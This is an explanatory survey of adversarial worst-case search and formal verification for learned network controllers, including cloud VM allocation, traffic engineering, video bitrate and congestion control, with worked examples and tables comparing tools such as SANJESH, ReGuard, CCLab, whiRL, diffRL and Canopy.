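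The search in LENS was checked on demand pinning, a rule for which MetaOpt can prove the worst case. LENS reached the same gap as MetaOpt, but more slowly. It also found a gap 3.75 times as large as MetaEase did in the same time. Karimi and colleagues, however, had reported that MetaEase matched MetaOpt for this rule on the same network. The two tests allowed different demands, and each team reported the better result for its own tool.

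### Two prediction errors on one server

A cloud's virtual machine (VM) allocator combines several predictions in each decision. A VM is a computer simulated in software, and many VMs share one physical server. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar et al., 2025) studies the allocator that a large public cloud uses for VMs requested by its own teams. Users tend to request more capacity than they need, so the allocator uses predictions to pack VMs more tightly.

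Two models made of decision trees make predictions about each new VM. The CPU model predicts whether the VM will use at least 65% of its CPU, and the lifetime model predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. A fixed rule then scores each server by how much capacity would remain after placing the VM there. The rule sorts the scores into ranges, called buckets, and picks a server at random from the fullest bucket. It uses three buckets for VMs predicted to be short-lived and five for those predicted to be long-lived, so it packs long-lived VMs more tightly.

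If the CPU model underestimates how much CPU a VM will use, the VM's server can end up with more work than it can handle. The operator then has to move running VMs to other servers (live migration), which uses network bandwidth.

The two models' errors can make each other worse. In an invented example, server A has 3 free cores out of 10 and server B has 5. A new VM will need 4 cores and run for one hour. A correct CPU prediction counts it as 4 cores and a wrong one as 2. The score is the share of the server's cores left free, and the buckets are equally wide.

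| CPU prediction | Lifetime prediction | Servers in the fullest bucket | Chance that server A overloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct (short) | B | 0% |
| Correct | Wrong (long) | B | 0% |
| Wrong | Correct (short) | A and B | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong (long) | A | 100% |

If the CPU prediction is correct, the VM doesn't fit on A, so the lifetime error does no harm. If the CPU prediction is wrong, the VM seems to fit on either server and would leave 10% of A or 30% of B free. Both scores fall in the first of three buckets (0 to 33%), so the rule picks between A and B at random. With five buckets, the first would end at 20% and contain only A. If there were nine servers like B, the CPU error alone would overload A one time in ten, and both errors together would still overload it every time.

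### How accuracy statistics limit the search

Bostandoost and colleagues' tool, SANJESH, extends MetaOpt to systems with uncertain predictions. It searches for a sequence of VMs, together with the models' predictions and the true values, that makes the allocator perform as badly as possible compared with an oracle. A search free to choose any predictions would make every one wrong, so SANJESH sets limits based on the allocator's records, including how often each model is right, how often both are wrong about the same VM, and which VM types arrive when.

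SANJESH turns each of these rates into a range of allowed counts, wide enough to include 99.99% of random sequences. Suppose the CPU model is right for 70% of VMs. In a sequence of 200 VMs, it would be right 140 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The range extends 3.89 standard deviations either way, from about 115 to 165. The search can include as many as 85 errors, where 60 would be typical, and assign them to the VMs where they do the most harm. In a sequence of only 10 VMs, the same formula would allow anywhere from 2 to 10 correct predictions, which would hardly limit the search.

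The solver found nothing in 24 hours when given a sequence of 200 VMs all at once, so SANJESH solves for five VMs at a time and carries the state of the servers from one group to the next. This can miss combinations that build up over a longer sequence.

SANJESH then checks whether a real VM could have produced each pair of predictions. The two models share inputs such as the type of VM and its arrival time, so two errors that are each plausible may be impossible for the same VM. SANJESH discards the impossible pairs and searches again.

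### What trace replay missed

The cloud's operators had estimated risk by replaying recorded VM requests. Bostandoost and colleagues compared this with SANJESH on three weekdays of production data from July 2024, each with millions of requests. They measured migration risk, the average number of overloaded servers in each ten-minute period, and tested two further versions of what SANJESH found:

| Sequence of VMs | Order of arrival | Migration risk compared with replay |
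|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the recordings (replay) | Sampled | 1 |
| Found by SANJESH | Found by SANJESH | up to 4 times |
| Found by SANJESH | Random | about 3.5 times |
| Only those of SANJESH's VMs that appear in the recordings, plus a random sample of others | Random | about 2 times |

Shuffling the order removed little of the risk, so most of it comes from which VMs arrive together. The last version contains only VMs that the cloud had handled, in no special order, and its risk is still twice the estimate from replay. Replay can include all of these VMs and still miss the problem, because a random sample rarely has enough of the difficult ones together.

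Replay also underestimated how many servers the allocator wastes. It found cases where the allocator used 2 more servers than the oracle, and SANJESH found cases with up to 16 more.

Bostandoost and colleagues' measurements mostly trace the risk to errors in the CPU model, although they argue that the main danger lies in how models' errors combine. When they added a prototype model that predicts memory use and ran SANJESH with all three models making errors, the risk was only 6% higher than when the CPU model alone made errors. Lifetime errors alone caused no extra risk, as in the example above. Using SANJESH, they estimate that a CPU model 10% more accurate would halve the worst-case risk.

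They also simulated drift by changing the true labels for 20% or 40% of the data. At 40%, the worst-case risk rose by 3% when the CPU labels changed and by 7% when the lifetime labels changed. They conclude that operators could retrain the CPU model weekly instead of daily. The evidence for this is weak because the test measured the change in worst-case risk. The search for the worst case already assumes many badly placed errors, so drift can add little to the risk it finds, but ordinary performance might still decline noticeably. They also acknowledge that three weekdays can't include weekend or seasonal changes.

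### Are the worst cases realistic?

These searches can construct inputs that no network will ever receive, but for some systems, restricting the search to realistic inputs changes the result little. When Namyar and colleagues limited MetaOpt to realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites communicate and those that do are close together, demand pinning's gap shrank by less than 1%.

For the learned systems, keeping LENS within the training limits removed almost three quarters of LMTE's gap and about 85% of Teal's. The remaining gaps, 15.4% for LMTE and 9.4% for Teal, may still come from unrealistic traffic, because the limit on a single demand is the same for every pair of sites. If the busiest pair reached 80 units in training and a quiet pair never exceeded 2, LENS can still assign 80 to the quiet pair. Gravity-model traffic depends on the sizes of the sites, so LENS can stay within both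 limits and produce a matrix unlike any in training. LENS can also limit how many pairs communicate and over what distance, but the reported gaps for LMTE and Teal were measured without those options.

Limits based on the training data can also exclude realistic traffic. If that data contained no surges like those in customer traffic on Microsoft's WAN, the limits would rule out the inputs an operator most needs to test. They are better suited to traffic that bandwidth brokers already cap.

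The objection is weakest against SANJESH. About 46% of the high-risk combinations of VM features that it found had close matches in the production recordings, with arrival times less than 20 minutes apart. (One passage of the study gives this figure for whole sequences, which would be much more surprising.) The version built entirely from recorded VMs also has twice the risk found by replay. The full fourfold increase is less certain, because the search may approach the unfavorable end of several 99.99% ranges at once, and a random sequence would reach that end of any one range only about once in 20,000 tries.

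Under any limits, the gap a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst case unless a solver has proved that nothing worse exists. A small gap may just mean that the search was poor, as when hill climbing found nothing in four attempts.

Like any regret, the gap also doesn't measure how often the bad input occurs. A traffic controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If inputs like LENS's worst one occurred once in 10,000 decisions, the network would lose that traffic for less than an hour a year. If they occurred every Monday morning, the operator would have to buy more capacity or replace the controller. A large worst-case gap doesn't show that a rule-based controller would be safer, either. Demand pinning has no trained model and still lost 33.9% of capacity on one network. Alizadeh and colleagues ran LENS on demand pinning, but with different limits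 on demand than for LMTE and Teal, so the gaps aren't comparable.

More independent confirmation would also strengthen these findings. Pooria Namyar is an author of all five studies, and no outside team has published a replication of the SANJESH analysis, which depends on a cloud provider's private records.

An operator who finds a bad input still needs a way to fix the system. With demand pinning, the fix was one extra condition in the rule, and a second search confirmed that it worked. Bostandoost and colleagues suggest assuming that every VM needs somewhat more CPU than predicted, and testing each new version of a model on the cases SANJESH found before deploying it. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest retraining learned systems on the inputs LENS finds, but they have not yet tried it, and they note that improving the worst case may reduce average performance.

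## Searching for network conditions that defeat controllers acting step by step

LENS and the other tools for allocators search for a single bad input, such as one traffic matrix. This doesn't work for a controller that acts step by step, because its earlier choices affect its later inputs.

Suppose a player has just downloaded a 4.8-megabit chunk in 2 seconds. Pensieve's inputs include a download time of 2 seconds and a speed of 2.4 megabits per second. A search that edits inputs directly might raise the download time to 10 seconds and leave the speed unchanged. Together, these values imply a 24-megabit chunk, which is bigger than any in the video. Pensieve may choose badly on this input, but no real player will produce it.

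A useful search therefore varies the conditions outside the controller, such as the bandwidth at each moment, and uses a simulator or emulator to compute what the controller would have measured. This makes the search much larger, since even ten possible speeds for each chunk of a 48-chunk video give 10⁴⁸ sequences.

### Early adversarial traces

Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to generate network conditions in which a given controller performs badly. The agent's reward grows as the controller falls further below the best achievable score, and a penalty for abrupt changes in bandwidth keeps the traces fairly smooth. They applied the method to video streaming and congestion control, and used it to make learned controllers more robust.

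Xia and colleagues found no public code for this method, so they reimplemented it for comparison with Genet, their curriculum for training controllers. Bitrate controllers trained on the adversarial traces did worse than those trained with Genet. They think a trace's smoothness is a poor indicator of whether any controller could do well on it, so the agent can pick traces from which a controller can learn little.

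### Congestion control

Much of the later work tests congestion controllers, which set the congestion window, the limit on how much data a sender may have in transit at once. A link of 100 megabits per second with a 20-millisecond round trip holds 2 megabits, or about 170 full-size packets. A smaller window leaves part of the link's capacity unused. If the window is larger, the extra packets wait in a queue, which adds delay, and the network drops packets once the queue is full.

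Cubic, a widely used rule-based controller, shrinks its window when packets are lost. BBR, which Google developed, estimates the link's capacity and shortest round-trip time and sets its sending rate from these estimates. Sage is a neural network that learned from recordings of many rule-based controllers.

### ReGuard's two-level search

ReGuard, by Hè and colleagues, solves one problem inside another. The outer problem is to find the sequence of conditions with the largest regret, and the inner one is to find the best reference controller for that sequence. The operator limits which sequences count, for example by capping the bandwidth or how fast it may change. The search repeats four steps:

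1. A reinforcement-learning agent observes the system and picks the next condition, such as the bandwidth for the next interval.
2. ReGuard runs the tested controller and the reference controllers under that condition, each with its own queues and history.
3. It compares the tested controller's score with the best reference score.
4. The difference becomes the agent's reward.

Nobody can compute the ideal controller for a long, unpredictable sequence, so learned controllers are compared with existing rules. Sage is compared with the best of three rule-based controllers, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Park, a learned load balancer that assigns jobs to servers of different speeds, is compared with three simple rules, including one that sends each job to the server where it would finish soonest. ReGuard instead compares Pensieve with the best result from trying every combination of bitrates over the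 next few chunks, using their true future bandwidth.

The Sage test runs real congestion-control code in an emulator, so every copy must get the same link change at the same moment. In *AdvNet* (2026), a successor to the 2019 work, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues abandoned a reinforcement-learning attacker because small timing differences made the runs drift apart. Instead, they generate each trace whole with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates the worst traces found so far. Hè and colleagues modified the emulator to keep the copies synchronized and to end a comparison early if they diverge.

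### What the gap proves

Hè and colleagues prove how the gap ReGuard finds relates to the worst one. Write R(found) for the regret under the conditions ReGuard returns and R(worst) for the largest regret under any allowed conditions. Let ε be how far the search falls short of the largest gap it could have measured, and δ how far the stand-in falls short of the best reference controller under the worst conditions. Then

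R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

A weaker stand-in can only make the measured gap smaller, so the true regret is at least as large as the measured gap. Under the worst conditions, the measured gap is at least R(worst) − δ. The search comes within ε of the largest measurable gap, so it finds a gap of at least R(worst) − δ − ε.

If ReGuard measures a gap of 60, ε is 5 and δ is 8, the worst gap lies between 60 and 73. The lower bound holds whatever ε and δ are, but calculating the upper bound requires both, and nobody knows ε. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't guarantee a good search.

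### What ReGuard found

According to the study's abstract, the three controllers did 43% to 64% worse than was achievable, but those figures cover only Park and Sage. Pensieve's gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each additional point means a gap ten times as large.

| Controller | Gap on ordinary traces | Largest gap from another search method | Gap found by ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
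| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% (random search) | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' method) | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 (random search) | 4.84 |

Sage's score is 0.60 × (speed / capacity) + 0.25 × (shortest round-trip time / current round-trip time) − 0.15 × loss. A perfect controller scores 0.85, and one that sends almost nothing without causing queues or losses scores 0.25, which is 71% lower. The largest gap ReGuard found for Sage was 70%, so Sage apparently nearly stopped sending under those conditions.

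In one such case, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's on the same changing link. When the bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11. It needed 9 seconds to regain half its earlier window, while BBR needed 0.05 seconds. However, BBR's window had reached 1,342 packets 0.1 seconds after the drop, which would take about 3 seconds to drain at 5 megabits per second. Recovering this fast is right only if the drop is brief, and neither controller has that information at the time. Some of Sage's regret therefore comes from judging its choices in hindsight.

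Park's failure is easier to call a mistake. When small jobs dominated, it sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% on ordinary workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. The size of the gap is less clear because its maximum was 204%, which can't be a share of achievable performance. The percentage may instead measure how much higher Park's cost was.

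The Pensieve result depends on extreme conditions. In ReGuard's traces, bandwidth falls as low as 0.001 megabits per second, about 1/2,000 of the average in the Norwegian 3G recordings. At that speed, a 4-second chunk takes 20 minutes to download at the lowest bitrate and nearly 5 hours at the highest, and any viewer would leave long before it arrived. Pensieve once chose the highest bitrate where the reference chose the lowest. Each second of stalling loses 4.3 points, so that one choice put Pensieve about 69,000 points behind, roughly the size of the average gap.

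Random search also beat the 2019 method by a wide margin on Pensieve and Sage. The difference partly reflects which conditions each method could reach, because random search draws from the full range while the 2019 method penalizes abrupt changes.

### Rules that override the controller

ReGuard then turns the failures it found into protection, without retraining the controller:

1. It compares the controller's choices with the reference's, decision by decision. Where the reference did clearly better, it labels the state "back off" or "push harder". Otherwise the label is to leave the controller alone.
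2. A rule-learning program looks for simple conditions that predict the labels. It describes each measurement relative to normal operation, such as "in the lowest 10%".
3. In use, ReGuard checks the current measurements against the rules and corrects the controller's action only if one matches.

One of Sage's rules makes it more aggressive, raising its action by a small fixed step, when packet loss is low but the average and maximum delivery rates are both in the lowest 10%. For Pensieve, the rules set a minimum and maximum bitrate, and ReGuard picks the bitrate in that range that Pensieve scores highest. The rules and controller together took at most about half the time available for a decision.

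Hè and colleagues compared the rules with two kinds of retraining. These are the remaining gaps. They are normalized differently for each controller, so they can be compared only within a column. "Found" means new traces from ReGuard's search that the rules had not learned from.

| Version | Pensieve, ordinary | Pensieve, found | Sage, ordinary | Sage, found | Park, ordinary | Park, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
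| Unprotected | 0.565 | 633 | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.0029 | 0.335 |
| ReGuard's rules | 0.459 | 95 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.0023 | 0.091 |
| Fine-tuned on traces from all search methods | 0.604 | 580 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.0041 | 0.135 |
| Retrained with Genet's curriculum | 0.702 | 1,329 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.0052 | 0.287 |

The rules closed 85% of the gap for Pensieve and 80% for Sage. Hè and colleagues report 79% for Park, but they compare the 0.091 in the table with the 43.5% from the earlier test. Using only the table's figures gives 73%.

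Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, halved Sage's gap on the traces found by the search but made its gap on ordinary traces 15 times as large. A neural network uses the same weights for every decision, so training it on rare conditions also changes what it does in common ones. A rule changes the controller's choice only when it matches.

The comparison probably understates how well fine-tuning can work. The rules were learned from the reference controllers' better choices, while Sage was fine-tuned on recordings of its own behavior on the difficult traces, which contain few examples of what it should have done.

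### How far the rules reach

The rules also helped on traces from other search methods. They removed 75% of Pensieve's gap on random traces and 90% of Sage's gap on traces from the 2019 method. They helped less where the original gap was small, removing only 22% of Pensieve's gap on traces from Indago, a tool that learns to predict failures from a controller's training runs.

Hè and colleagues also reran the search on the protected controllers, added the new failures to the data and learned the rules again. After three rounds, the largest gap the search could find had fallen from 64% to 4% for Sage and from 33% to 2% for Park. This is good evidence that the rules fixed the weaknesses this search can find, but a different search might still find others.

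The rules also work poorly when situations look the same but require different actions. After a sudden drop in bandwidth, Sage's measurements may be identical whether the drop will last half a second or a minute. A rule to send more aggressively helps in the first case but builds up a queue in the second.

Rules learned from failures can correct only the kinds of mistake those failures contain. The two example rules Hè and colleagues give for Pensieve both cap its bitrate, because its failures involved requesting too high a bitrate on very slow connections. A cap would not help on the fast connections where Pensieve did badly in He and Liu's tests. An operator moving to a new kind of network would have to repeat the search under that network's conditions.

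### CCLab: the opposite ranking

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, found that two learned congestion controllers, Orca and Canopy, held up better than hand-designed ones. In Orca, a neural network periodically resets the congestion window, and a rule-based controller adjusts it in between. Canopy is a later controller whose training includes formal verification, which the next section covers.

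The first test corrupted one input, the controller's estimate of the shortest round-trip time, by up to 50% in either direction. Bandwidth utilization, the share of the link's capacity a controller uses, fell by 3 percentage points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas (a rule-based controller that monitors delay) and 15 for BBR. This test can create combinations of inputs that no network would produce. Chen and colleagues present it as a check on sensitivity to measurement errors, not a realistic attack.

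In the second test, Chen and colleagues trained an agent for each of six controllers to set the network's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second, with a limit on how fast the bandwidth could change on average. Each agent was rewarded for lowering utilization but penalized if queueing delay fell below its usual level, so it couldn't succeed just by making the controller more cautious. Chen and colleagues then ran all six controllers on the worst trace from each agent and compared the results with each controller's average on random traces with the same limits.

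| Controller | Utilization on random traces | On the trace made for it | Lowest on any of the six traces | Largest drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| TCP LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

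TCP LP's drop is partly intentional, since it was built for background traffic that gives way at the first sign of congestion. The learned controllers seem to have done well because they changed their windows sharply as the bandwidth rose and fell, while Cubic tracked the bandwidth only loosely. In the ReGuard case, by contrast, Sage failed because its window stayed small long after a drop.

The ranking depends heavily on traces made for other controllers. Cubic lost 7.7 points on the trace made for it, less than Orca's 10.1. Its largest loss came on the trace made for Vegas, so the search aimed at Cubic missed a far worse case. This gap is an example of the search error ε and shows how large it can be. The searches aimed at Orca and Canopy may have missed worse cases too.

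Chen and colleagues also retrained Orca on a mix containing 20% adversarial traces. Utilization on the adversarial trace rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, while utilization on random traces fell only from 95.6% to 94.7% (90.8% in another of their tables). With 50% adversarial traces, utilization on random traces fell to 69.6%, and with 80% to 33.7%. With only 10%, the controller got worse on both kinds of trace, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affect the results. Fine-tuning can therefore work better than it did in Hè and colleagues' tests, but an operator has to check each retrained model on ordinary traffic.

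### Why both results can hold

ReGuard compares a learned controller with the best rule-based one on the same trace, while CCLab compares each controller with itself on easier traces. On the trace CCLab made to be hard for Orca, Cubic and Illinois both used about 10 percentage points more of the capacity than Orca did, with less queueing delay. That is a clear failure of a learned controller by ReGuard's measure. On the trace made to be hard for Vegas, Orca used 15 points more than Cubic. ReGuard's search would pass over that trace because it only rewards conditions in which some rule-based controller does better than the learned one.

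ReGuard's result therefore doesn't show that BBR is safer than Sage. Ahmed and colleagues tested all 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, all hand-designed. They searched for weaknesses in each one, using the others in turn as the reference. Every controller did much worse than some other under certain conditions. When only throughput counted, BBR did more than 80% worse than every reference, because the search had triggered a kernel bug. The search didn't trigger the bug in a newer kernel, but it still found conditions in which BBR was far slower than Cubic. The choice of reference also mattered, because when delay counted as much as throughput, only 6 of the 16 references exposed a large weakness in BBR.

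The two studies also searched different conditions. CCLab changed only the bandwidth, up to 96 megabits per second, and kept the link's delay fixed at 10 milliseconds. ReGuard's emulator can also vary delay and packet loss, and the case in which Sage did so badly includes packet loss and drops in bandwidth from 150 megabits per second. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the delay was critical for creating bad conditions, so Orca and Canopy may have weaknesses that CCLab's search could not find.

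The studies have no learned controller in common. Sage's neural network makes every decision, while Orca keeps a rule-based controller running underneath, which may limit the damage from a bad decision. CCLab also left BBR out of its bandwidth test, although BBR beat Sage decisively. Settling which kind of controller is more robust would require running one search over the same conditions for Sage, Orca, Canopy, BBR and Cubic, with each as both target and reference, as Ahmed and colleagues did for the Linux controllers.

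## Formal verification of learned controllers

A search such as ReGuard's can find conditions in which a controller does badly, but it can't prove that no others exist. Formal verification can, for some questions. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range of inputs, and a property, which states how the network should respond to those inputs. It may prove that the property holds for every input in the range, return a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or run out of time without an answer.

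### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented bitrate controller whose only input is the measured speed s, between 0 and 5 megabits per second. It has two units of the most common kind, called ReLU, which replace any negative value with 0:

first unit = max(0, s − 1)

second unit = max(0, s − 3)

bitrate = 0.5 + first unit − 2 × second unit

Suppose the operator wants proof that the bitrate never exceeds 4 megabits per second. There are infinitely many speeds, so nobody can test them all. A verifier can instead work through the cases in which each unit is above 0 or stuck at 0:

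| Speed | First unit | Second unit | Bitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | s − 1 | 0 | s − 0.5 |
| 3 to 5 | s − 1 | s − 3 | 5.5 − s |

The highest bitrate is 2.5, at a speed of 3, so the property holds.

Another method bounds each unit's output separately. Over the whole range, the first unit is at most 4 and the second at least 0, so the bitrate is at most 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the two units never reach those values at the same speed. Splitting the range gives tighter bounds of 2.0 for speeds from 0 to 2.5, 3.25 from 2.5 to 3.75, and 3.0 from 3.75 to 5, which together prove the property.

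Suppose the operator wants to verify that a faster connection never gets a lower bitrate. The controller picks a bitrate of 2.5 at a speed of 3 and 1.5 at a speed of 4, so the verifier returns these two speeds as a counterexample. If the check covered only speeds from 0 to 3, the verifier would prove that the property holds.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce about a billion. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out most of these cases. Of the three verifiers discussed below, Marabou splits the problem into cases, Gurobi is a general-purpose optimizer that needs an on/off variable for each undecided unit, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes bounds and splits ranges.

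### whiRL: checking chosen situations

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) argue in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that network controllers suit formal verification unusually well. Unlike an image classifier, which works from raw pixels, a controller receives a few measurements that engineers chose, so its network can be small and an engineer can say what it should do in a given situation. Their tool, whiRL, uses Marabou to check three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: Pensieve, the congestion controller Aurora, and DeepRM, which assigns a cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs.

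whiRL could neither prove nor refute that Pensieve avoids the top bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty and recent downloads have been slow. It did find cases where Pensieve fails to raise the bitrate when the buffer is large and downloads are quick.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first property in about 20 minutes with whiRL 2.0, an improved version of whiRL. The proof covers only 111 download histories. In each, the buffer is 4 seconds, the last chunk was at the second-lowest bitrate, and the last eight downloads all took the same time, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. A history that alternates between 5 and 10 seconds is not covered. The formula is also weaker than the property's description, which says that Pensieve should lower the bitrate. It only requires some other bitrate to score higher than the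 top one, so a jump from the second-lowest to the second-highest would pass.

whiRL can also check several decisions in a row by linking copies of the network, one for each step. Every copy adds units, so the first version looked only a few steps ahead and could prove little about longer runs. whiRL 2.0 adds a method called k-induction. To prove that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate while conditions stay excellent, the verifier looks for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which it doesn't. If there are none, Aurora can never go k steps without a raise, however long the run.

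Amir and colleagues proved this in a few seconds with k = 2. They also proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when many packets are lost, which needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours, even though the network has only 48 hidden units. The first version of whiRL had found that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions. Both results can be true, because the proof allows Aurora to lower its rate at one step as long as it raises it at the next.

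Amir and colleagues also used the verifier to find differences between several copies of Aurora trained to about the same average reward. They searched for cases in which each copy failed to slow down despite heavy loss. Some copies failed only when the ratio of packets sent to packets delivered had recently varied by a factor of two or more. Others failed once that ratio passed a fixed level.

### diffRL: comparing a controller with itself

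Checking chosen situations requires an engineer to guess which ones matter and to know the right action in each. Zangooei and colleagues avoid both requirements with a tool called diffRL, which checks whether a controller responds sensibly when its inputs change slightly. Their general property is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in a chosen range and every allowed change s

where π(x) is the action the controller takes on input x, f measures the difference between two actions, and d is the largest difference allowed. They call such properties symbolic because x stands for a whole range of inputs. They test two kinds:

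- **Robustness** means that small changes should not have large effects. Every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and the condition is |π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d.
- **Monotonicity** means that the action should move in the expected direction. Only the input in question changes, by up to ε and in one direction. If the action should rise with the input, the condition is π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d. (The paper's general formula has the opposite sign, but its test of Aurora uses this one.)

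With ε = 1 and d = 0.5, the invented controller fails the monotonicity test because raising the speed from 3 to 4 lowers the bitrate by 1.

Existing verifiers can't check such a property of Pensieve directly. Pensieve picks the bitrate with the highest of six scores, and over a whole range of inputs the verifier can't tell in advance which score will win. diffRL solves this by making two copies of the network, one receiving x and the other x + s, and splitting the property into sub-properties. It lists every pair of choices that would break the rule. In the tests, a fall of three or more levels counted as a violation, which leaves six pairs for a monotonicity property:

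| Choice on x (Mbps) | Forbidden choices on x + s (Mbps) |
|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0.3 |
| 2.85 | 0.3, 0.75 |
| 4.3 | 0.3, 0.75, 1.2 |

For each pair, the verifier checks whether any x and s could produce it. With the two winners fixed, this check reduces to a set of simple comparisons between scores. If all six pairs are impossible, the property holds, and any possible pair gives a counterexample. Robustness also forbids upward jumps, so 12 pairs must be checked.

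### What held and what failed

Zangooei and colleagues tested three properties of Pensieve with ε = 0.01. The bitrate should not fall sharply when measured throughput rises or when the buffer grows, and it should be robust to small changes in all its inputs. They allowed 600 seconds for each pair and varied how much of each input's range the test covered. At 60% or 80% coverage, the verifiers resolved most pairs, and most were safe. They still found violations, including cases in which higher throughput led to a much lower bitrate. At 100%, many more pairs went unresolved, especially for robustness.

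These percentages overstate how much the proofs cover. If the six inputs that describe the available bitrates stay fixed, 19 inputs vary, and 80% of each range contains only 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, of all combinations. Many of the excluded combinations could never occur on a real connection, but because the test trims both ends of each range, it also leaves out the emptiest buffers and slowest speeds, where a bad choice is most likely to cause a stall.

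The most striking counterexamples came from CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users called slices. In one, the network was nearly idle, and changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised a slice's allocation from 3 of the 30 units of capacity to 29. Measurement noise could cause such a jump, and Zangooei and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit it. In another, queues were about half full and the network had recently broken its service guarantees. A small change in the inputs cut the slice's allocation from 9 units to 1, which would take capacity from users who might already be getting poor service.

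Aurora's action is a number that raises or lowers the sending rate, so diffRL checked whether a small change in the inputs could turn a clear increase into a clear decrease. When each input was limited to 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved all three properties. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three, and the other two verifiers ran out of time. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs covered about 4% of the possible input combinations.

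Zangooei and colleagues also checked Pensieve at several points during training. Early versions violated the throughput property more often than later ones, which mostly satisfied it. But a few violations remained at the end of training, and some sub-properties that had held earlier no longer did. The old proof therefore doesn't apply to a retrained model, so an operator who installs a new model every day would have to run the verifier every day too.

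Smaller networks were easier to verify. A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,000 and left about 45% fewer pairs unresolved. For CMARS, a three-layer network with 15 possible actions violated more properties than a two-layer one, though a difference between two trained networks could be due to chance.

No single verifier was best. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the pairs that got an answer could be settled by only one of the two usable verifiers. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer CMARS networks but timed out on some queries for the three-layer ones. On one three-layer network, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi did.

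### Canopy: verification during training

diffRL checks a network after training. Canopy brings a verifier into the training of Orca, the congestion controller that pairs a neural network with Cubic. It uses two rules about queueing delay, measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. If recent delays have all been above 0.75, the window must not grow.
2. If recent delays have all been below 0.25, the window must not shrink.

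At each training step, the verifier replaces the measured delays with one of these ranges and leaves the other inputs at their measured values. It then bounds the resulting change in the window, much as in the hand-worked example. Canopy scores the share of the possible changes that the rule allows. A yes-or-no result would give training little guidance, because a slightly better network would usually still fail. If delays are high and the window could change by anything from −6 to +2 packets, the rule allows 6 packets of that 8-packet range, for a score of 0.75. The training reward is 75% Orca's usual reward and 25% this score.

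Canopy's developers compared it with Orca on 18 synthetic bandwidth traces and four recordings from real networks. At every step, they split the range of delays into 50 pieces and counted the step as proved only if the rule held for all 50. They trained a separate version of Canopy for the third property in this table:

| Property | Steps proved for Canopy | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window must not grow when delay is high | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
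| Window must not shrink when delay is low | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| A 5% error in measured delay must not change the window by more than 1% | 44–70% | Under 5% for Orca |

The first version of Canopy also kept queues shorter than Orca did. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones. It used up to 5% more of the capacity than Orca with small buffers, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers. When the developers added random errors of up to 5% to the delay measurements, Orca's utilization fell by as much as 18%, and that of the robust version of Canopy by at most 2%. Canopy was also less sensitive than Orca in CCLab's tests, which corrupted a different input.

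The developers also tracked Orca's verification score during ordinary training. The score fell as the usual reward rose, so this training was moving the controller away from the rules. Adding the verifier made training nearly five times slower.

Canopy doesn't guarantee that the controller always follows its rules. Each proof applies to one moment, with every input except delay fixed at its measured value, and between a third and a half of the steps had no complete proof. A missing proof doesn't necessarily mean the controller broke a rule, because the bounds may be too loose, as they were at first in the hand-worked example. Canopy's lower sensitivity to noisy measurements is therefore important evidence that it behaves better and is not just easier to verify.

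### What a proof leaves out

A proof about how a neural network responds to a set of inputs doesn't show that its responses are good. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller that always takes the same action is both robust and monotonic.

whiRL proved that the learned cluster scheduler DeepRM satisfies the rule that it should never rank waiting as its best action when all resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs. It also found counterexamples to two related rules that require DeepRM to wait when no resources are free. whiRL 2.0 explained these results by showing that, when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. DeepRM satisfied the first rule only because it never ranks waiting first with such a queue.

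Engineers can also choose the wrong property to verify. Amir and colleagues require Aurora to slow down when delay is low but it loses at least half of its packets, as happens on links that drop excess packets instead of queueing them. Canopy's second rule forbids shrinking the window when delay is low, regardless of packet loss. On such a link, the two rules appear to require opposite actions.
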